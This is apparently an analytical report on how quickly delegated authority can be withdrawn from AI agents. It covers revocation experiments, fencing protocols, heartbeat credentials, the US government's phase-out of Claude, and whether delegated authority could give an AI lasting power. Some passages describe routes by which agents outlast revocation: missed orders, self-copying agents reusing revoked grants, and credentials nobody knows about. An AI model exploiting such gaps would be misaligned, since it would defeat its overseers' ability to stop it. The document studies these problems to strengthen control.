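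The experiment also covered only one cloud region and one kind of fault. It relied on an experimental Keycloak feature and on connecting software that the researchers wrote. A bug in their gateways probably didn't cause the failure, though, because the same failure occurred when they replaced their own blocking code with OPA, an independently maintained program for enforcing access rules.

Keycloak also lets receivers collect messages themselves, but this would not necessarily have helped, because it no longer offered a message that the receiver had already acknowledged. Liu and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as keeping a message pending until the gateways confirm that they have enforced it.

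### The same fault with a live agent

The program in the main experiment sent all its requests regardless of how the gateways responded, but a live agent can respond to each result by retrying, switching tools or giving up. Liu and colleagues therefore ran MCPMark's own agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, on ten file and database tasks. They paused the agent after its first action, before it saw the result, and logged out of its Keycloak session. They let it continue once both receivers had verified the message.

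| | Gateways got the order | Order stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later requests | 17 | 18 |
| Later requests | 31 | 344 |
| Later requests allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Resulting changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

When the gateways refused its requests, the agent usually gave up after one or two refusals. A more persistent agent would have made more attempts, but the gateways would presumably have refused those too. The two columns describe different sets of requests, because the agent's choices depended on the answers it got. A missed revocation also didn't always lead to a change, since in four of the 20 runs in the right-hand column the agent either stopped or made requests that changed nothing.

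The agent passed the benchmark's check in only 4 of 60 runs, 20 of which involved no revocation. An agent can evidently make many unwanted changes even when it performs its task poorly.

### Why delivery receipts can't prove completion

Liu and colleagues proved that records that stop at storage can't establish completion. The main experiment showed this in practice, because the second receiver's record looked the same in normal and faulty rounds. Always answering "incomplete" doesn't solve the problem, because it is wrong in the normal rounds.

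Liu and colleagues wrote a monitor that also collects evidence from the gateways and the tools behind them, and tested it on eight invented cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that counts a revocation as complete once it is stored wrongly passed the other seven. A rule that requires receipts from all gateways wrongly passed five, including three in which a forbidden request had already succeeded or been allowed. The monitor made no mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers designed both the monitor and the cases. It was also fairly slow with many gateways, taking 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 of them.

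The researchers also simulated ways to repair a failed delivery among 1,000 gateways. When 20% of the gateways were cut off from the direct message, a design in which gateways could also get the revocation from one another allowed 0.9 outdated requests per gateway, compared with 50.5 for a design in which gateways regularly fetched a log. The first design needed eight messages per gateway instead of six, and when 50% of the gateways were cut off, it exceeded the message limit the researchers had set in advance.

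### Accounting for work already under way

Even if every gateway rejects the agent's requests, work it started earlier may continue elsewhere. According to Zhu and Wang, earlier research found that the stop controls in agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) don't always end all the work an agent has started.

Zhu and Wang propose a stricter goal called "root-scoped authorization quiescence". A root is an original source of authority, such as one manager's approval. After a root is withdrawn, the system is quiescent for that root when no new protected action can rely on it and every relevant action accepted before the block took effect has a record. Other work may continue, and earlier actions are not undone.

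In their example of the queued message and the reservation, the remote worker has two roots, A and B, and somebody withdraws A. Zhu and Wang's protocol ends the work for A but not the work for B, in five steps:

1. The issuer permanently retires A's current authorization, so nobody can create new credentials under it.
2. Each service that carries out protected actions installs a fence, a local rule that refuses anything relying on the retired authorization.
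3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before its fence was in place, including anything that arrived between steps 1 and 2.
4. A coordinator matches every message that one service sent under A with a record that another service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. The worker may continue a piece of A's work under B only if B's authority is sufficient by itself and a new check approves exactly the same operation.

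The fence at the provider stops the worker from completing the reservation under A's authority, while the worker's tasks for B continue. If B independently authorizes the same reservation, step 5 can preserve it. If the reservation needs approval from both A and B, B's approval alone is not enough.

Step 4 matters because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is in transit between them. This happens when the first checks its outgoing queue just before sending the message and the second checks its incoming queue just before receiving it.

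Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases on local software, with harmless records in place of real actions. The most informative cases compare what happened to the same kind of action when it was already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the operator did | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and got an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Retired the root but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
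| Retired the root and installed a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also worked after a restart and against a second process that had loaded its data before the revocation. All 17 cases produced the expected results, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records falsified to test it. But Zhu and Wang wrote the protocol, the expected results and the checker, so the tests mainly show that the software follows its design.

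The test suite never contacted an uncooperative outside service, so it provides little evidence about them. The protocol depends on each service to install a fence and report what it has accepted. If a service offers no way to query it, block an action, wait for an expiry or get a final confirmation, the protocol returns the verdict "indeterminate", as it did in the two cases with missing evidence. More testing can't remove this limit, because two services can give identical answers even when only one still holds a task that will take effect tomorrow. A company that uses even one such service might never get confirmation that an agent's authority has ended, even if it has.

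Authority is even harder to withdraw from agents that rewrite their own software. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of 100 that creates two modified copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full budget, together they can spend 200. A copy that is offline when its ancestor loses authority may later present a stored grant, and restoring an old version of an agent may restore a grant that was revoked. Zhu and Wang propose dividing the budget among the copies, treating every restored version as new, and checking each action against a current record of revoked ancestors. These safeguards cover only actions that go through that check.

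### VERA: working out who should lose access

Before anyone can enforce a revocation, they have to know which sub-agents it affects. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for agents that may have authority from several sources. Withdrawing one grant should cut off exactly those agents that no longer have any chain of valid grants leading back to a trusted source. If *G* is the graph of all grants, *e* is the withdrawn grant, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents with at least one such chain, the agents to cut off are

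reach(*G*) − reach(*G* − *e*)

This gives the same result as the weak form of cascading revocation, in which Eli keeps the access he got from Carla. VERA adds signed evidence, so another organization can check the result without querying a central service or storing the whole graph.

Simpler rules can cut off too many agents or too few. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn grant also removes shared agents that somebody else has authorized. A company that follows only its own records misses sub-agents at other organizations. The researchers replayed 1,960 withdrawals in workflows they had built with LangGraph, a widely used agent framework. The first rule picked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases and the second in 49.0%. VERA was right every time, but only because its rule defined the right answer. The percentages depend on how the researchers designed the workflows and don't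 measure how often companies would make these mistakes.

A system that revokes several grants at once must calculate the effect of all the revocations together. If an agent has one grant from Ben and one from Carla, withdrawing either alone leaves the agent with a valid grant. A system that calculates each withdrawal separately and combines the results will therefore fail to cut off the agent when both grants are withdrawn. In random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled cases.

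A list of what each agent can do now is not enough to apply such a rule. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *ResidualAuth* that two histories can produce the same current permissions but require opposite decisions after the same revocation. For example, if one agent got its access from Ben and another got the same access from Carla, their current permissions match, but only the first agent should lose access when Ben's grant ends.

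VERA needs little computing time. For 2,000 agents, finding the ones to cut off took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second. VERA does this once per revocation, not for every action. The administrative demands are larger. Each organization has to sign every grant it makes and keep a signed, complete list of the grants its own agents have accepted, so that nobody can conceal a surviving one. The design assumes that organizations have exchanged keys in advance and don't sign contradictory statements. It also assumes that any one grant is sufficient, so an agent that needs two approvals would require a different rule. VERA relies on other systems to deliver the revocation, so it makes revocation more complete but not faster.

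### Heartbeat credentials

Notice of a revocation is difficult to deliver when agents work across many organizations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that, without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a kind of lease that ends without an announcement.

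In the recommended setup, a parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every ten seconds. Its sub-agents must attach a recent heartbeat to each request and sign the combination with their own keys. The service checks the signatures using a stored public key and refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old by its own clock. When an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and all its sub-agents soon lose access even if the network is down. The longest possible wait is

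maximum heartbeat age + interval between heartbeats + clock error

or 30 + 10 = 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

Deochake tested this by shutting down the parent of five agents, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, while they were working. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds the test lasted. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 in an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, shutting down the top agent in a four-level hierarchy cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds. The theoretical limit in both tests was 20 seconds.

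Deochake describes the design as a 90-fold improvement, comparing its 40-second window with the full lifetime of a one-hour token. The improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold. An issuer could also achieve a 40-second window with 40-second tokens, but it would have to keep renewing each agent's token. A parent instead signs one heartbeat for all its sub-agents, and sending it to 1,000 of them uses only about 16 kilobytes per second. In the tests with a live model, the checks added 0.7% to the time the agents needed.

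The main drawback is that legitimate agents also stop when heartbeats fail to arrive. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A network outage is worse because it can stop every sub-agent within 40 seconds. The parent could hand out heartbeats in advance to cover short outages, but a sub-agent could also use them after the parent had been shut down.

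The 40-second limit holds only if the services' clocks are accurate and the parent's signing key is secure. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the limit grows to 70 seconds. An intruder who steals the key can keep producing heartbeats that services accept until they learn over the network that the key is no longer valid. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is stored in secure hardware and cannot be extracted.

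Cutting off a single sub-agent is less secure than cutting off all of them. The parent stops sending that agent heartbeats, but every sub-agent receives the same heartbeat, so another one could pass it on. Heartbeats also don't cancel a request that a service has already accepted, and the operator gets no confirmation that access has ended. Liu and colleagues rejected a heartbeat design in their simulation partly because it lacked this confirmation.

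### Limiting the number of actions

A fast agent can do a lot in 40 seconds, so another proposal limits the number of actions instead of the time. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a credential works for a fixed number of operations, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, simulated an agent that performs 100 operations a second. After revocation, the agent completed 6,000 operations with a 60-second token, 2,400 with delayed checks, 500 when the revocation order took five seconds to arrive, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 operations. These results follow directly from the settings (100 × 60 is 6,000), but only the 50-operation limit would stay the same if the agent were faster.

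The drawback is more frequent contact with the issuer, in this example twice a second. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents limited to 50 operations each could still perform 500 in total. Enforcing one limit across several agents requires a shared count. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy the same single item. To prevent two purchases, the system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in one indivisible step.

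## Would an AI system's authority end quickly?

People can stop an AI agent either by making its credentials fail, as in the experiments, or by no longer running the language model that chooses its actions. How quickly an AI system would lose its authority depends on which of these the people in charge can do and whether they want to.

### Reasons to expect a fast end

A hosted model runs on its operator's servers. After each action, the agent's software sends the result to those servers and waits for the model to choose the next step. If the operator stops responding, the agent takes no further steps. A dismissed employee can still try old passwords from home, but a hosted agent can't try anything unless somebody runs the model for it. The operator also doesn't have to reach every gateway to stop the agent, because all its decisions come from the operator's servers.

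This argument is very strong for decisions the model hasn't made yet, but it doesn't apply to decisions it has already made. In the conference example, the deposit scheduled for Friday goes out even if the model stops on Wednesday. The agent's credentials also stay valid, and the company may give them to a replacement model the same afternoon. A company that stops a model for misbehaving still has to revoke everything the agent held.

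The operator also knows its customers, since it bills them. It can close one account or all of them without the kind of search that Cloudflare had to make for its leaked credentials. But it may not know what its customers' agents can reach, and could close a company's account without learning that the company's agent had a key to the payroll system. The company may not know either. Executives told CloudEagle that IT departments can't see many of the applications in use, so a company may have agents that it doesn't know to retire.

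Short-lived tokens end a forgotten agent's access within the hour if the agent has stopped running, because access lapses unless something renews it. But programs renew tokens automatically, so a forgotten agent that is still running keeps its access indefinitely. The *Exposed by Design* audit also found that many tools don't use expiring tokens.

Finally, an agent has no employment contract, so its operator can stop it on a suspicion, save its work, investigate, and restart it if the suspicion was wrong. An employer would need a good reason to do that to a person. However, stopping an agent causes little disruption only if nobody urgently needs its work.

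### Reasons to expect a slow end

Customers' dependence on an AI system is probably the best reason to expect delay in ending its authority. Customers' objections delayed some of DigiCert's revocations for days. Customers would raise similar objections to withdrawing authority from an AI service that runs a hospital's scheduling or a bank's fraud checks, and some of those objections would be right. A customer can reduce its dependence by keeping a substitute ready and testing it regularly, but this costs money every year and the substitute may never be needed. People tolerate more disruption in an emergency than in a contract dispute, so a delay in one doesn't predict the same delay in the other.

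An agent's access may also be spread over many organizations. Suppose an agent has accounts at 30 of them, and each has a 95% chance of closing its account within a day of the request. If they act independently, the chance that all 30 close their accounts in that time is about 21%. A common issuer addresses this problem. When all the services accept tokens from one source, a single decision can cut off access at all of them, as happened with the Salesforce tokens in the Salesloft Drift breach. This works only for services that check with the issuer or receive its orders. In the Keycloak experiment, half the gateways never got an order that the system had recorded as delivered.

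Derived credentials and queued work can outlast both the agent's token and the model. Limits on token lifetimes, complete task records and Zhu and Wang's fences all help, but they help less when more of the agent's work happens outside systems that cooperate.

Some copies of a model run where its developer can't switch them off. A developer may publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Or a developer may supply the model for installation on a customer's own systems. But a bank can refuse a program's token without knowing where the program runs, so such a copy can still lose its authority, provided somebody knows which credentials it uses.

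### The US government's order to stop using Claude

The largest real test so far came when the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The order arose from a contract dispute, not from anything a model had done. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, partly inside contractors' products. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

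| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gives the Pentagon and similar users six months |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders removal within 180 days |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the government's orders but leaves the Pentagon free to change suppliers |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a parallel exclusion under a different law |
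| 27 August | The six months end, and the California court rules mostly for Anthropic |
| 1 September | The 180 days end |
| 10 September | A Pentagon official estimates that 90% of the work has moved |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the exclusion |
| Early October | Latest reported use |

Several civilian agencies acted within hours. On 27 February the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration told agencies that its shared AI service would drop Anthropic's models immediately. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the week after the 27 February announcement. These agencies had little to decide and didn't need to detect anything first, and an agency could shut off most use by closing one service.

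Fast blocks weren't necessarily complete. The Department of Homeland Security planned to use its firewall to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools, which would not remove Claude from a product a contractor ran elsewhere. State Department officials received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and to remove it as a subcontractor. On 2 March the health department told employees to find out what depended on Claude. Trade associations told the court that their members had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Anthropic's help. Code written by a model stays in a product after the model is gone, and it isn't obvious that anyone should have to remove it.

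The Pentagon moved much more slowly. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, is quoted there as saying that the leadership was alarmed at depending on one supplier "without another alternative". According to Scientific American, staff have to remove each integration separately, and any replacement needs security approval before they can use it on a classified system. One expert told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

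Within a week of the order, CBS News reported that the military had used Claude in the Iran war (Ticong, 2026, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*). This didn't break the order, because the phase-out had just begun. Some parts of the military stopped early. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton) quotes a colonel who said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, a military data platform. The Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (TechNews, 2026). TechNews calls this earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, but it is exactly 180 days after 5 March.

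On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, the Maven work had moved months before, and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later, Pentagon officials confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources said that use had continued until early October, including in operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*).

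If those sources are right, the withdrawal took about seven months and overran both deadlines by roughly a month. Both their account and Michael's could be true if the late use was in systems other than Maven. Neither account is very firm evidence, because the BBC's sources are anonymous and Michael had a reason to present the change as smooth. His 90% was a spoken estimate, and he didn't say whether it counted systems, users or tasks.

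The lawsuits make the delay harder to interpret. After 26 March, the orders that the California court had suspended no longer bound anyone, so continued use wasn't necessarily disobedience. But the court allowed the Pentagon to keep changing suppliers, and the Pentagon did so. Most of the work had already moved when the appeals court ruled on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1.

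The dispute isn't over. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request.

Some agencies also got new access while others were removing the old. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in about April. NASA had cut at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks before. The number of ways in, *n* in the completeness fraction *k*/*n*, was therefore still growing after the order to close them all. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that parts of the NSA lost access to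 Mythos 5 in June.

The Pentagon chose to take nearly all of the seven months. Claude did nothing to prolong its use, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier. The Pentagon could presumably have shut Claude off in February if it had been willing to do without it. The case is therefore little evidence of how quickly the military would stop a model that it believed was sabotaging an operation. It also shows only how long it took to replace one AI supplier with others, since the Pentagon moved the work to models from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. Arranging to do the same work without any AI might have taken much longer.

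Michael justified the exclusion partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence to the court that it can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and can't see what users ask it. The government didn't rebut this. So the developer had no off switch here, though such a switch is the best argument that an AI system's authority would end quickly. The most important customers have good reason to want it that way. A military that fears a sudden cutoff will prefer a model that only it can turn off, which leaves the decision to the organization that would lose most by turning it off.

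### Four situations

The expected delay varies so much between AI systems that a single answer would be misleading, so the table applies the stages of delay to four kinds of system.

| Situation | Noticing | Deciding | Sending and enforcing | Finding derived credentials | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent at one company | None if planned | Short | Up to a token's lifetime | Short if records are complete | Employees |
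| Faulty agent with access at many companies | Possibly long | Long if customers depend on it | As long as the slowest company takes | Long | Certificates |
| System with credentials nobody meant to give it | Probably the longest delay | Short | Short for each known credential | Long | Intruders |
| Model run by someone else | Depends on what outsiders can see | Separate decision by each service | Separate at each service | May never be complete | Certificates |

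A cooperative agent that has finished its project is like an honest employee on their last day, but its access may be easier to end, because software can record every account it creates and the company can set an end date in advance. The likely failure is that nobody remembers to retire it. An agent has no payroll entry or laptop to remind anyone, and employers often close departing employees' accounts late even though they usually have both reminders.

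Suppose a supplier's billing agent works for 300 companies and starts paying some invoices twice. The payments look like ordinary work, so it may take weeks before anyone notices. The supplier can then stop a hosted model in seconds, but the 300 companies would have to pay their invoices some other way. DigiCert faced a similar choice, but a certificate with a faulty check does no harm by itself while customers argue for more time. The agent would keep paying invoices, which should make its customers less patient with delay. The supplier might instead remove the agent's permission to pay but let it continue preparing invoices for a person to approve.

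An agent can come across a credential by accident, for example an administrator's password in a shared drive it was asked to sort. Revoking the agent's own token doesn't affect that password, which won't appear in any list of the agent's permissions. Intruders are the better comparison even if the agent has no harmful aim, because the difficulty is finding out what it has. Companies that Mandiant investigated took a median of 14 days just to learn of an intrusion. The search should be easier with an agent if the operator has a complete record of what it read, because the operator can check that record for passwords and keys and have their owners replace them.

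When somebody else runs the model, its developer is like a certificate issuer whose customer's private key has been stolen. The issuer can't recover the key and can only tell others to stop accepting the certificate. Similarly, the developer can withdraw support or a license, but the services the model uses have to refuse its credentials themselves. The evidence on intruders becomes more relevant if the person running the model is a criminal who keeps acquiring new access. A customer like the Pentagon can take every step needed to end the model's authority, but on its own schedule.

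### How much can happen before access ends

Even a fast revocation leaves time for some actions. The number is at most

actions = agents × rate × window

where the rate is the number of actions each agent can complete per second. Two cases from earlier sections provide realistic rates. After Opexus fired him, Muneeb Akhter deleted a database every 35 seconds on average. In Deochake's test with ordinary tokens, five agents made 175 tool calls in 45 seconds, or 0.78 per agent per second. The group of 1,000 agents is invented.

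| Who still has access | 5 seconds | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at Akhter's rate | 0 or 1 | 26 | 103 |
| One agent at Deochake's rate | 4 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 1,000 such agents | 3,900 | 700,000 | 2.8 million |

The person takes 103 actions in an hour. A single agent can take as many in a little over two minutes, and the 1,000 agents together need 0.13 seconds, which is less than two 80-millisecond round trips to the issuer. No revocation order could reach the 1,000 agents in time to hold them to 103 actions.

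If Opexus had ended Akhter's access after 15 minutes, he would have deleted about 26 of the 96 databases at that pace. An agent that could delete one database with each call would have deleted all 96 in about two minutes, so ending its access after 15 minutes would have saved none, while ending it after five seconds would have saved about 92. The one-hour token is a reasonable compromise for people partly because most of them don't do much in the hour after they lose their jobs, but a program in the middle of a task keeps working at full speed.

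The formula exaggerates the danger in some ways, because most actions are harmless, services often limit how many requests they accept, and an agent can run out of things to damage. But it covers only the time after the order. If someone takes ten minutes to notice a problem, cutting the window from 15 minutes to five seconds reduces the total from 25 minutes to about ten, and the 1,000 agents can still complete some 467,000 actions before anybody gives the order. A company that uses many agents therefore needs limits that work before anyone notices a problem, such as a cap on total actions or human approval for irreversible ones.

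### Does delegated authority give an AI lasting power?

Delegated authority is a weak basis for lasting power by itself, because it works only while other people's systems accept it. An AI system that manages a company's bank account can't keep that power once the bank refuses its credentials, however capable it is. One well-organized company might take an hour to end a hosted agent's authority. The civilian agencies that dropped Claude show that even large organizations can act within hours or days if they depend little on a system.

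Power that comes from dependence lasts longer. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's model after publicly calling the company a security risk, because it had no replacement ready. That dependence gave Anthropic little control over the Pentagon, which stopped using the model once it had substitutes. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake and now wants several. Having several protects the Pentagon against losing any one supplier, but not against a problem that all the models share. An organization may still be unable to work without any model, even if it can switch between them in a month.

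Authority that lasts only five minutes can also have permanent effects. A deleted database with no backup stays deleted, and a payment may be impossible to recover. These harms give the system lasting power only if it also gains something it can keep using, such as access nobody knows about. Anyone who argues that delegated authority will give an AI lasting power should therefore explain why people wouldn't withdraw it. The most plausible explanations are that people don't know the authority exists or that they depend too much on what the AI does for them.
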